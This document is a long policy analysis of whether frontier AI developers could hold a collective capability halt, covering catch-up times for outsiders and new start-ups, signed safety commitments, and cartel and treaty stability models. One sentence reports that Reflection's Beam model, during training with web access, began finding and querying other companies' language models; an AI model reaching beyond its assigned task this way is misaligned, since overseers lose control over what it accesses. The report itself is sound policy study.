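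It is too early to learn anything from Anthropic's latest steps. Even if the delayed training run had begun on time, it would not have produced a model for rivals to imitate by early December. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei says he will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. The 14-day rule restricts only how Anthropic uses its own newest model, so outsiders lose nothing from it.

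Anthropic's new defences against distillation may provide a better test. If they work as well as Anthropic claims, and other US developers adopt similar ones, Chinese developers' scores should rise more slowly in 2027. But tighter chip controls could have the same effect, and it would be hard to tell which had caused the slowdown.

### The August halt at half speed

The calculation for an all-American halt shows how much these doubts matter. In August Moonshot was 5.15 points behind Claude Fable 5.

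*Speed unchanged, at 14 points a year.* 5.15 / 14 = 0.368 years, or 4.4 months

*Speed cut by half, to 7 points a year.* 5.15 / 7 = 0.736 years, or 8.8 months

Halving the speed immediately is a generous assumption, because Moonshot could still learn from models already on sale. It may be more realistic to let the speed fall gradually as the gap closes. Let v be the outsider's speed when the halt begins and a the speed it can manage with no one to learn from. If the help it gets is proportional to the remaining gap, and the gap starts at g, then

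time until the outsider reaches the ceiling = g × ln(v / a) / (v − a)

With v at 14 and a at 7, the halt lasts 6.1 months. For the ceiling to hold for a full year, a would have to be only about 1.2 points a year, which means more than 90% of Moonshot's speed would have to come from the leaders.

Moonshot could also speed up during the halt. If AI assistance doubled its pace, roughly the effect METR found at Anthropic, the company would reach the ceiling in 2.2 months.

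These adjustments make less difference to who must join. If every developer gains 14 points a year, a one-year halt from August needs ten members. If every Chinese developer dropped to half that pace at once, while Google, Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines kept their current pace, DeepSeek would take 12.5 months to reach the ceiling and Zhipu 18, so the coalition could do without them. It would still need the other eight, including Moonshot and Alibaba.

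## New developers founded by former laboratory staff

A one-year halt from August 2026 would have needed Thinking Machines Lab as its tenth member. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the company in February 2025. If the nine larger developers had halted in August 2025, when Thinking Machines was six months old, its first model would have ended the halt eleven months later. Few people drawing up a list of members in 2025 would have included it. A company founded after a restraint begins could also end that restraint, if it can reach the ceiling in time.

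### Nine companies and how far they have got

Investors call these start-ups neolabs. Fortune (2026) describes them as the next generation of frontier AI companies, many started by veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI began in much the same way. Most of the figures below for the newer companies come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting firm FutureSearch.

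| Company | Founders came from | Founded | Money raised | Known computing power | First model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Early 2021 | About $7 billion by early 2024, counting commitments | Rented from Google and Amazon | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others | March 2023 | About $12 billion by December 2024 | About 200,000 Nvidia chips by early 2025 | Grok 3, February 2025 |
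| Mistral | Google DeepMind and Meta | April 2023 | About €2.8 billion by September 2025 | 18,000 Nvidia chips announced in 2025 | None |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | Rented from SpaceX and Nebius | None (Beam, October 2026, is well behind) |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | OpenAI | June 2024 | $7–8 billion | Ten times its mid-2026 level by mid-2027 | Nothing released |
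| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | February 2025 | Over $2 billion | At least 1 gigawatt, starting in early 2027 | None (Inkling 2 Small, November 2026, is well behind) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | Late 2025 | $1.1 billion | A large Nvidia cluster on Google Cloud | Nothing released |
| AMI Labs | Meta | Late 2025 | $1.03 billion | Undisclosed | Nothing released |
| Discovery Loop | Google | August 2026 | First round not yet closed | Google Cloud | Nothing released |

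Mistral and xAI started within about a month of each other. By August 2026, xAI was about five months behind the leader and Mistral was 17. Funding probably explains much of the gap, since xAI raised several times as much in its first two years as Mistral did.

SSI is the hardest to judge. Its total depends on an estimate of $5 billion for Nvidia's stake, which neither company disclosed (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). In late August one of its investors said a first model was days away (Globes, 2026, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*). Well into October, FutureSearch still described SSI as a company that deliberately ships nothing. AMI Labs has nothing on sale either. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat told TechCrunch that it was still researching and building, and gave no timetable for a product (Okaz, *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*).

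Reflection and Thinking Machines have models that outsiders can test. Reflection's Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, when a model needed 54 to rank fifth. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports a score of 31 for that model.

### Catching a frontier that stands still

Anthropic took about 38 months from its founding to release Claude 3 Opus, its first model to lead Epoch's index. (The index dates that model to February 2024, but Anthropic released it on 4 March.) xAI took 23 months to release Grok 3, which came close to the frontier but did not lead the index. The leading developers kept improving their models during this time. If they had halted when a start-up was founded, it would only have had to match the best model of that day. The time it took to reach that level is therefore a better guide to how long a halt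 would last.

| Company | Months to match the best model at its founding | Months to come near the moving frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 at most | 38 |
| xAI | 17 | 23 |
| Thinking Machines | 17 at most | Not yet |
| Reflection AI | 31 at most | Not yet |

The "at most" figures count the months until each company's first public model, which had already passed the target. Anthropic, for example, started when GPT-3 was the best model and released Claude in March 2023, but it had a working version in 2022. xAI's target was GPT-4, and Grok 2 beat GPT-4's original published scores in August 2024.

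Elon Musk set up xAI in the same month that he signed an open letter asking all developers to pause work for six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4. If everyone else had paused, xAI would still have been about a year from matching GPT-4 when the six months ended.

These companies are the ones that succeeded, and most start-ups will take longer or never get that far. But a company founded today can skip pretraining by starting from a strong open-weight model, which Anthropic could not do in 2021. The remaining work can be done quickly. Reflection's reinforcement learning run for Beam lasted four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, and scores were still rising when it ended, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). That is about 7 million chip-hours, or $35 million at an assumed price of $5 an hour.

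A start-up that started from Kimi K3's published weights would have begun about 5 points below Claude Fable 5. If it already had money and chips, it might have closed that gap in well under 17 months. But Moonshot, which built Kimi K3, has the same weights and knows much more about how to improve them, so it would probably have closed the gap first. Starting from published weights speeds up new companies, but it doesn't make them the nearest outsider unless the developers that publish the best weights have joined the coalition.

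### Would a pause create its own rivals?

One argument is that restraint defeats itself by encouraging new companies. Some researchers who want to build the next model leave companies that have agreed to wait. Customers who want models more capable than the agreed limit can't buy them from anyone. Investors then fund a new developer outside the agreement, because it can hire those researchers and sell to those customers while the leading developers have promised not to compete.

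California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids almost any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful trade, and since 2024 it has done so regardless of where the employee signed. An engineer there can resign and start a rival immediately, provided she takes no code or trade secrets. British courts, by contrast, enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used some that lasted up to a year. Chinese law allows up to two years. Such a clause could keep someone out of the industry for the whole of a 90-day halt, but in California the coalition would have to rely on pay and persuasion.

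Few people would have to leave the existing laboratories to start a new developer. SSI has about 50 employees. FutureSearch's central forecasts for the six newest companies in the table that had been founded by August, including Reflection, total only 44 senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by August 2027. Many employees signed the July letter, but their companies employ thousands who did not.

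A pause may not drive these people to leave, since several of the best-known founders left because they wanted more caution. Anthropic's founders wanted OpenAI to take safety more seriously. According to Globes, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted slower and safer development and fell out with Sam Altman over it. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* adds that his team reportedly had fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI after ChatGPT's success. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun left Meta because he considers large language models a dead end.

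This evidence against the argument is weaker than it looks, because no leading developer had held back for long before the summer of 2026, so staff had little opportunity to leave over a pause. Even cautious founders add to the number of developers. Anthropic had the best publicly tested model in August 2026, so every coalition that hopes to hold the frontier now needs it. Its founders' caution may make it more willing to join, but the coalition would not have needed it if they had stayed at OpenAI.

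Staff also leave start-ups for large companies. A third of the Thinking Machines team has left, some for Meta, as Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. Large companies can keep hiring people away from start-ups during a halt.

The claim about unmet demand seems weaker. During a halt, the leaders keep selling their existing models, so a start-up has no unserved market until it passes the ceiling. Before then, it competes with everyone else on price. Reflection already does this with Beam, which it says needs fewer tokens to finish a task. The top Chinese models still outperform Beam on command-line work (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Demand goes unmet sooner when developers withhold a finished model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Existing outsiders will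 usually be the first to serve those customers, as Zhipu was with GLM-5.3.

### Money is plentiful and gets more useful

Investors already fund new AI developers, even with nobody pausing. SSI raised its first $1 billion within four months of its launch. In June 2026 Prometheus, an AI start-up that Jeff Bezos co-founded, raised $12 billion in one round, according to NDTV's *AI Founders Turned Down Bezos' Billions To Build Physics-First Model*. Kotite and Rosenberg, in *The Rise of NeoLabs*, put total funding for researcher-led labs since 2024 at over $40 billion, though they are investors and count more generously than The Economist.

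These sums are small compared with the leading developers' funding. OpenAI alone raised $11 billion in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), nearly half of what The Economist's 29 neolabs raised in two years. FutureSearch asks how such companies can compete when even Google, Meta and xAI struggle to keep up, and concludes that their investors must expect today's methods to stall. A halt would give those investors a better reason to invest, since the start-ups would no longer have to outpace competitors.

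It would also make the target cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. In a halt, the level to match stays fixed while methods improve. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the computing power it takes falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. If a run costs $1 billion on the day of the halt, and chip prices don't change,

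after one year: $1 billion / 2.8 = about $360 million

after two years: $1 billion / 2.8² = about $130 million

The average neolab in The Economist's count has raised about $790 million. It could not pay for the run on the first day of a halt, but it could after a year. After two years, the run would take about a sixth of its money. Salaries and failed experiments would add a lot to these costs. Even so, the number of companies that can afford to break a halt grows the longer it lasts.

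Governments are backing some of these companies too. The UK's Sovereign AI fund owns part of Ineffable. Reflection supplies the US Departments of Energy and War, and The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* describes it as central to White House efforts to wean allies off Chinese AI. A government may be reluctant to restrain a company it has chosen as its champion.

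### Who sells them computing power

A new developer needs chips as well as money, and only a few sellers can supply them in quantity. SSI relied mainly on Google's chips until Nvidia invested, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Google also supplies Thinking Machines, Ineffable and Discovery Loop. Nvidia has invested in SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection and Ineffable, and would provide about half of the $5–6 billion Thinking Machines wants to raise, as Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*.

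Reflection rents computing power from a direct competitor, SpaceX's AI unit. It agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The total, $6.3 billion, is more than Reflection has raised so far. FutureSearch reports that either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice, so if SpaceX joined a coalition, it could shut down most of Reflection's training within three months.

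A developer that stops training has an incentive to rent its idle chips to a start-up to help pay for them. An agreement that restrained only its members' own models could therefore lead members to supply the computing power for outsiders to train similar ones. Members would have to promise not to rent large clusters to outsiders, and other sellers would have to refuse as well. Nvidia's deal with SSI shows how hard that would be, since Nvidia took a customer from Google by offering more.

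### What the new companies say about pacing

Thinking Machines employees signed the July letter, alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They signed as individuals, so the company has promised nothing. It does take some care over releases. It first offered Inkling 2 Small with closed weights and planned to publish them only after outside safety tests.

SSI says it will keep safety ahead of capabilities, but that promise is about its own research and doesn't commit it to stop at a level others have chosen. SSI would also be an awkward member because the waits Amodei proposes exempt work on alignment and safety. A company whose only product is "a safe superintelligence" could claim that nearly everything it does is exempt.

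Reflection's position is further from the coalition's. In its mission statement, quoted in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026), the company argues that open systems are safer because more researchers can inspect them. An agreement that kept dangerous models closed would rule out its whole strategy. LeCun expects the important advances to come from systems that model the physical world, so a limit defined by how well a model predicts text might not cover his systems.

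### When a new company could end the restraint

A company founded on the first day of a six-week or 90-day halt would not matter before the halt ended. SSI needed up to four months to raise its first $1 billion, and xAI, which built unusually fast, took 122 days to get its first data centre running. SSI is the only start-up that could plausibly surprise the coalition, because it already exists and hides its results.

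A one-year halt has to include start-ups that are already close to the frontier, such as Thinking Machines. A company founded after the halt began would have to catch up much faster than xAI, which took 17 months. That might be possible by starting from published weights, but existing developers outside the halt are much more likely to catch up first.

New companies matter over a two-year period, because both of xAI's times (17 and 23 months) fit inside it and the cost of matching the ceiling would have fallen by almost nine tenths. FutureSearch's central dates for a frontier model from SSI, Reflection or Thinking Machines are 2031 or 2032, but the early ends of its ranges are November 2027, June 2028 and July 2028, respectively. If each company has a 10% chance of producing one by its early date, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one will have a frontier model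 by the end of July 2028 is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The chance would be higher if the leading developers stopped improving their models, because FutureSearch defines a frontier model as roughly one of the world's top five.

A long slowdown would also give newcomers time to catch up. In August Thinking Machines was 12.31 points behind Claude Fable 5. If the leaders slowed to half speed, gaining 7 points a year while Thinking Machines gained 14, it would catch them in about 21 months (12.31 / 7 years). Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would recur with each much more capable model, so over several years it would also help newcomers gain ground, though far less than the half-speed slowdown.

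Two of these companies, Reflection and Thinking Machines, would have to join an agreement on safeguards before their next releases, even if neither ever reaches the frontier. Reflection publishes its models' weights, and Thinking Machines plans to do the same. Reflection says that its model Beam performs about as well as GLM-5.2 on reasoning tests, and Zhipu needed only about two months to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which worried Anthropic. During training, Beam also began finding and querying other companies' language models when it had web access.

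## Who has signed which commitments, and who has not

A one-year halt from August 2026 would have needed ten developers to take part. Six of them signed the same international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, and five signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. No document was signed by all ten, and none of the signed documents sets a common limit on AI capability.

### Promises from before 2026

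Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese developer MiniMax. A signatory must assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable, and publish a framework for staying below them. It also promises not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below those thresholds.

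That promise is a conditional limit on capability, but each company chooses its own thresholds. Two signatories with identical models could both comply even if one stopped and the other continued. Zhipu signed in Seoul, and whether it broke its promise by publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 depends on the thresholds it had set.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their work, but the commitments don't limit how capable their models can be.

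The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to law, because signing it is one way for a company to show it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, the developer of a very capable model must define which risks it would accept, test for them, and hold the model back or add protections if the risks are too high. The limit is again conditional and the company again writes the criteria, but it must defend them to a regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

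OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members contribute to joint safety research and share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, but membership does not restrict what they train.

### The employees' letter

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks the US government to support work on tools for a slowdown. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now, so signing it doesn't commit anyone to a limit on capability. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause.

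OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces both statements. OpenAI said that AI may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and offered to help develop the tools. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive signed. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, signed as individuals.

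By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter, according to a count also in thezvi. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and are rough. Many of the most senior people signed, so these shares probably understate the letter's support among those who make decisions. But most employees at each company have not publicly asked for anything.

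### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls must also ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
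2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

These are safeguards and ways of checking them, so a company could pass every audit and still train the most capable model it can afford. The Accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, so six companies could each satisfy it in a different way.

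The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* finds that the Accord adds little to what frontier developers had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had both said they would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which is more than an ordinary audit requires. The Accord probably adds more at the other four companies.

The Accord's most useful clause for collective restraint may be the companies' agreement to meet regularly and set common standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this could work as the antitrust waiver Amodei had asked for, though nobody has tested that in court. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Altman tried to use the clause in November. He argued that discussing perplexity, the measure Pachocki wants to base common limits on, would serve the Accord's aim of shared standards. The same six companies could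 therefore agree on a ceiling without a new forum, but they have not.

For two months the Accord had no timetable. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
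| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

So the auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company sets its own standards, so the first audits can show whether it follows them but not whether they are strict enough. None of the milestones concerns how capable a model may be.

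### A standards body that is still a plan

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a standing organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The idea goes back to July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a mostly industry-funded US body to test the most powerful systems before release.

SAFA should count as a plan with three sponsors that so far binds nobody, although some coverage reads as if it already existed. The three companies have held working group meetings since July, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 15 September only that it was working with the other two on the idea. Nine days later, people familiar with the plan told The Information, for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic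 AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, some of whom had not yet been approached.

If it launches, SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026) relays these details from a report by The Information. The sponsors had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or who could be a member. None of its planned duties would limit capability, though a capability limit would need a common test.

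SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion is a serious penalty because US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong. A developer that left SAFA could carry on as before, unless Congress passed a similar law.

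The companies had originally wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

### The lists side by side

The table leaves out the Chinese commitments of 2024, which only Chinese companies signed. A dash means the developer is not known to have joined.

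| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU Code (2025) | Frontier Model Forum | July letter | White House Accord | Planned SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Founder | Company endorsed | Yes | Sponsor |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Founder | Company endorsed | Yes | Sponsor |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Founder | Staff signed | Yes | Sponsor |
| Meta | Yes | Refused | Joined 2024 | Staff signed | Yes | Not expected in first round |
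| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | – | – | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Founder | – | Attended, did not sign | – |
| Nvidia | Joined later | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Zhipu | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| MiniMax | Joined later | – | – | – | – | – |
| Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Thinking Machines | – | – | – | Staff signed | – | – |
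| Safe Superintelligence | – | – | – | – | – | – |

### Meta's position

Meta is the hardest of the large US developers to classify. When it refused to sign the EU Code in 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. By September 2026, Zuckerberg had helped to stall a federal standards body. He then signed the Accord on 29 September and called it "a significant positive step" the next day, in a post reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord* (2026).

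This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Zuckerberg had objected to new rules from outside and the Accord lets each company write its own.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, went further on 22 November, writing that it is hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He thought the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path" to avoid handing society over to AI. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the statement at length. Wang made it within hours of Pachocki's proposal for common limits, and it shares much of that proposal's reasoning. But he did not say what the industry should do differently, as Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos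 de la IA* (2026) points out. He also did not say whether Meta itself was on the default path, according to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*.

When challenged about this, Wang replied that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and had been a leader on the Accord. He said "all of our peers" had signed it. Microsoft had not signed it. Wang added that Zuckerberg wants every developer, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of its computing power to serving people and customers rather than to recursive self-improvement.

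That last idea is the closest Meta has come to proposing capability restraint. It resembles Stein-Perlman's suggested cap on computing power for research, except that it limits a share instead of an amount. If a company reserves 80% of its computing power for customers and then doubles the total, its researchers also get twice as much. The rule would also restrict Meta less than most developers, since Meta has billions of users to serve. Still, outsiders might be able to check a rule about computing power, and Meta has said that the rule would apply to Meta itself.

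### Refusing, not being asked and saying nothing

A developer missing from a list of signatories may have refused to join, or may never have been invited. An uninvited company might accept an invitation, while one that has refused will need a better offer or a legal requirement to join.

Few developers have refused outright, and those that did objected mostly to particular rules. xAI rejected the EU Code's chapters on transparency and copyright because it considered both harmful to innovation and the copyright chapter an overreach. It accepted the safety chapter, so its refusal of the other two is weak evidence of whether it would accept a ceiling. In September, Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down, as ABC News reports in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and he signed the Accord two weeks later.

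Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, raised a more fundamental objection, accusing the dominant US companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who gets to write them. Cohere isn't among the 13 developers that a two-year halt would have needed, so the ceiling would hold without it. But developers nearer the frontier could make the same complaint about SAFA, since 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be part of its first round of evaluations. David Sacks objects to Amodei's proposed law on similar grounds, arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments but start-ups can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A coalition that wants Thinking Machines as a member will need to answer this objection.

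A company can sign the Accord without accepting predictions of an AI catastrophe. Nvidia's Huang called such predictions "irresponsible" on 14 September and signed 15 days later. The Accord's controls are compatible with his view that the danger is exaggerated, but a ceiling on capability would not be.

The Chinese developers are missing from the Accord mainly because nobody asked them to sign. It is an agreement between the US President and US companies, signed three weeks after US agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models. Moonshot's absence is therefore no evidence that it would refuse. Beijing's description of the appeals for a slowdown as fearmongering is better evidence, since a Chinese company would find it hard to accept a foreign limit after its own government had said that. However, Zhipu and MiniMax did sign an international commitment in Seoul, which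 let them choose their own thresholds.

Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code. The Accord had no European signatories, so we can't infer Mistral's view of pacing from the company's absence.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed* gives no reason. Two months later Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, said there was "no path forward without regulation". That could mean Microsoft thinks a voluntary accord is too weak, but the company has not said so. thezvi found xAI's absence from the July letter conspicuous, and it is also unexplained.

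Safe Superintelligence has not joined any of the arrangements in the table and releases no models, so a coalition would not know what the company intends or how urgent it is to recruit it.

Google has signed nearly all of the commitments, but its support for a ceiling is still uncertain. On 30 November, Hassabis endorsed a call by the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Pachocki's and Amodei's proposals would restrict what Google trains or how it uses its newest model, while a principle about human control restricts neither until someone defines control.

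### Which missing developers matter

The table below compares each list with the ten developers that a one-year halt from August 2026 would have needed. Missing developers appear in order of their August scores, nearest to the frontier first.

| Commitment | Members among the ten | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 6 | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Thinking Machines |
| White House Accord | 5 | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Thinking Machines |
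| EU Code, safety chapter | 4 | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Zhipu, Thinking Machines |
| Frontier Model Forum | 4 | Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Thinking Machines |
| Planned SAFA | 3 | Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Zhipu, Thinking Machines |
| July letter (company endorsements) | 2 | Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Zhipu, Thinking Machines |

Moonshot comes first in every row, so an August halt by any of these groups would have lasted 4.4 months, whether the group included two of the ten developers or six. Adding Moonshot to the Seoul signatories would have extended the halt by less than a month, because Alibaba was close behind. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has signed the Chinese commitments, so a ceiling that only the signatories of those commitments accepted would not have held back the frontier at all.

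The most important absentees from the Accord, which covers safeguards, are Zhipu and Moonshot, because of their open-weight models' hacking capabilities. Reflection and Thinking Machines matter too, and both are American, so the White House could invite them immediately. Microsoft matters less here as long as its own models trail the leading ones, but it sells other developers' models to many customers.

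One suggestion in thezvi's discussion of the July letter is that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. If those two governments bound every developer in their countries, Mistral would have been the closest to the ceiling among the remaining developers with a score in August. It was 17 months away at the common pace and 33 months away at its own slower pace.

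## Whether members would join and stay

A one-year halt from August 2026 would have needed ten developers, and each would have had a reason to keep working while the other nine stopped. Economists have long studied this problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to produce less so that prices rise. The incentives in a safety agreement are much the same, because outsiders benefit from the members' restraint without making the same sacrifice.

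### When a cartel holds together

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, modelled an industry of identical firms. Some of them form a cartel and set the price, and the others sell as much as they like at that price. An outsider always earns more than a member, because it gets the same high price without cutting its output. They quote the economist George Stigler, who wrote that a firm trying to organise a merger can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

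Let M(k) be a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and O(k) an outsider's profit. The cartel is stable if two conditions hold:

O(k − 1) ≤ M(k), so no member gains by leaving

M(k + 1) ≤ O(k), so no outsider gains by joining

Outsiders earn more than members, but a member that leaves weakens the cartel and lowers the price it will get as an outsider. That loss can be enough to keep it from leaving. In one example, three firms is the only stable cartel size in any industry of four or more firms. With five firms in the industry, a member of the three-firm cartel earns 0.1374 in the example's units and would earn 0.1356 after leaving. A firm outside the cartel earns 0.1509 and would earn 0.1488 by joining as the fourth member.

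d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel. If the industry consists of infinitely many tiny firms, it never does, because no single departure affects the price. This is mildly good news for AI, where the developers near the frontier are few and some departures would matter a great deal. But a stable cartel can also be too small to achieve much. In the same example, three firms out of 100 would still be stable and would hardly move the price.

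### Why treaties stay small

Firms can usually bind themselves with contracts, but many countries don't allow cartel agreements, according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Developers that promised each other to stop training might therefore be unable to enforce the promise, just as no court can force a state to stay in a treaty. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of antitrust action may deter developers from cooperating.

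The economist Scott Barrett published a well-known analysis of self-enforcing environmental treaties in 1994. FAO works through one of his models, in which each of N identical countries decides how much pollution to cut. If a country cuts q and all countries together cut Q, then

the country's payoff = w × Q − c × q² / 2

where w is the benefit to each country from one unit of cuts and c determines the cost. A country acting alone cuts w/c. The signatories take account of the benefits to one another, so each of k signatories cuts k times as much. With ten countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25, the payoffs are as follows.

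| Signatories | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and the model assumes it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members. It achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

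This result assumes that the countries are identical, choose once and can't pay each other to join. It also assumes that when one leaves, the rest reduce their cuts to whatever now suits them best, and that this is the only penalty for leaving. If signatories instead fixed their cuts in advance and kept to them regardless of who left, the stable treaty would typically have no members. A fixed capability ceiling has the same weakness if the remaining members keep to it after someone leaves.

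With other cost and benefit functions, a stable treaty can include anywhere from no countries to all of them. But when there are many countries, large treaties form only where cooperation adds little to what the countries would do anyway.

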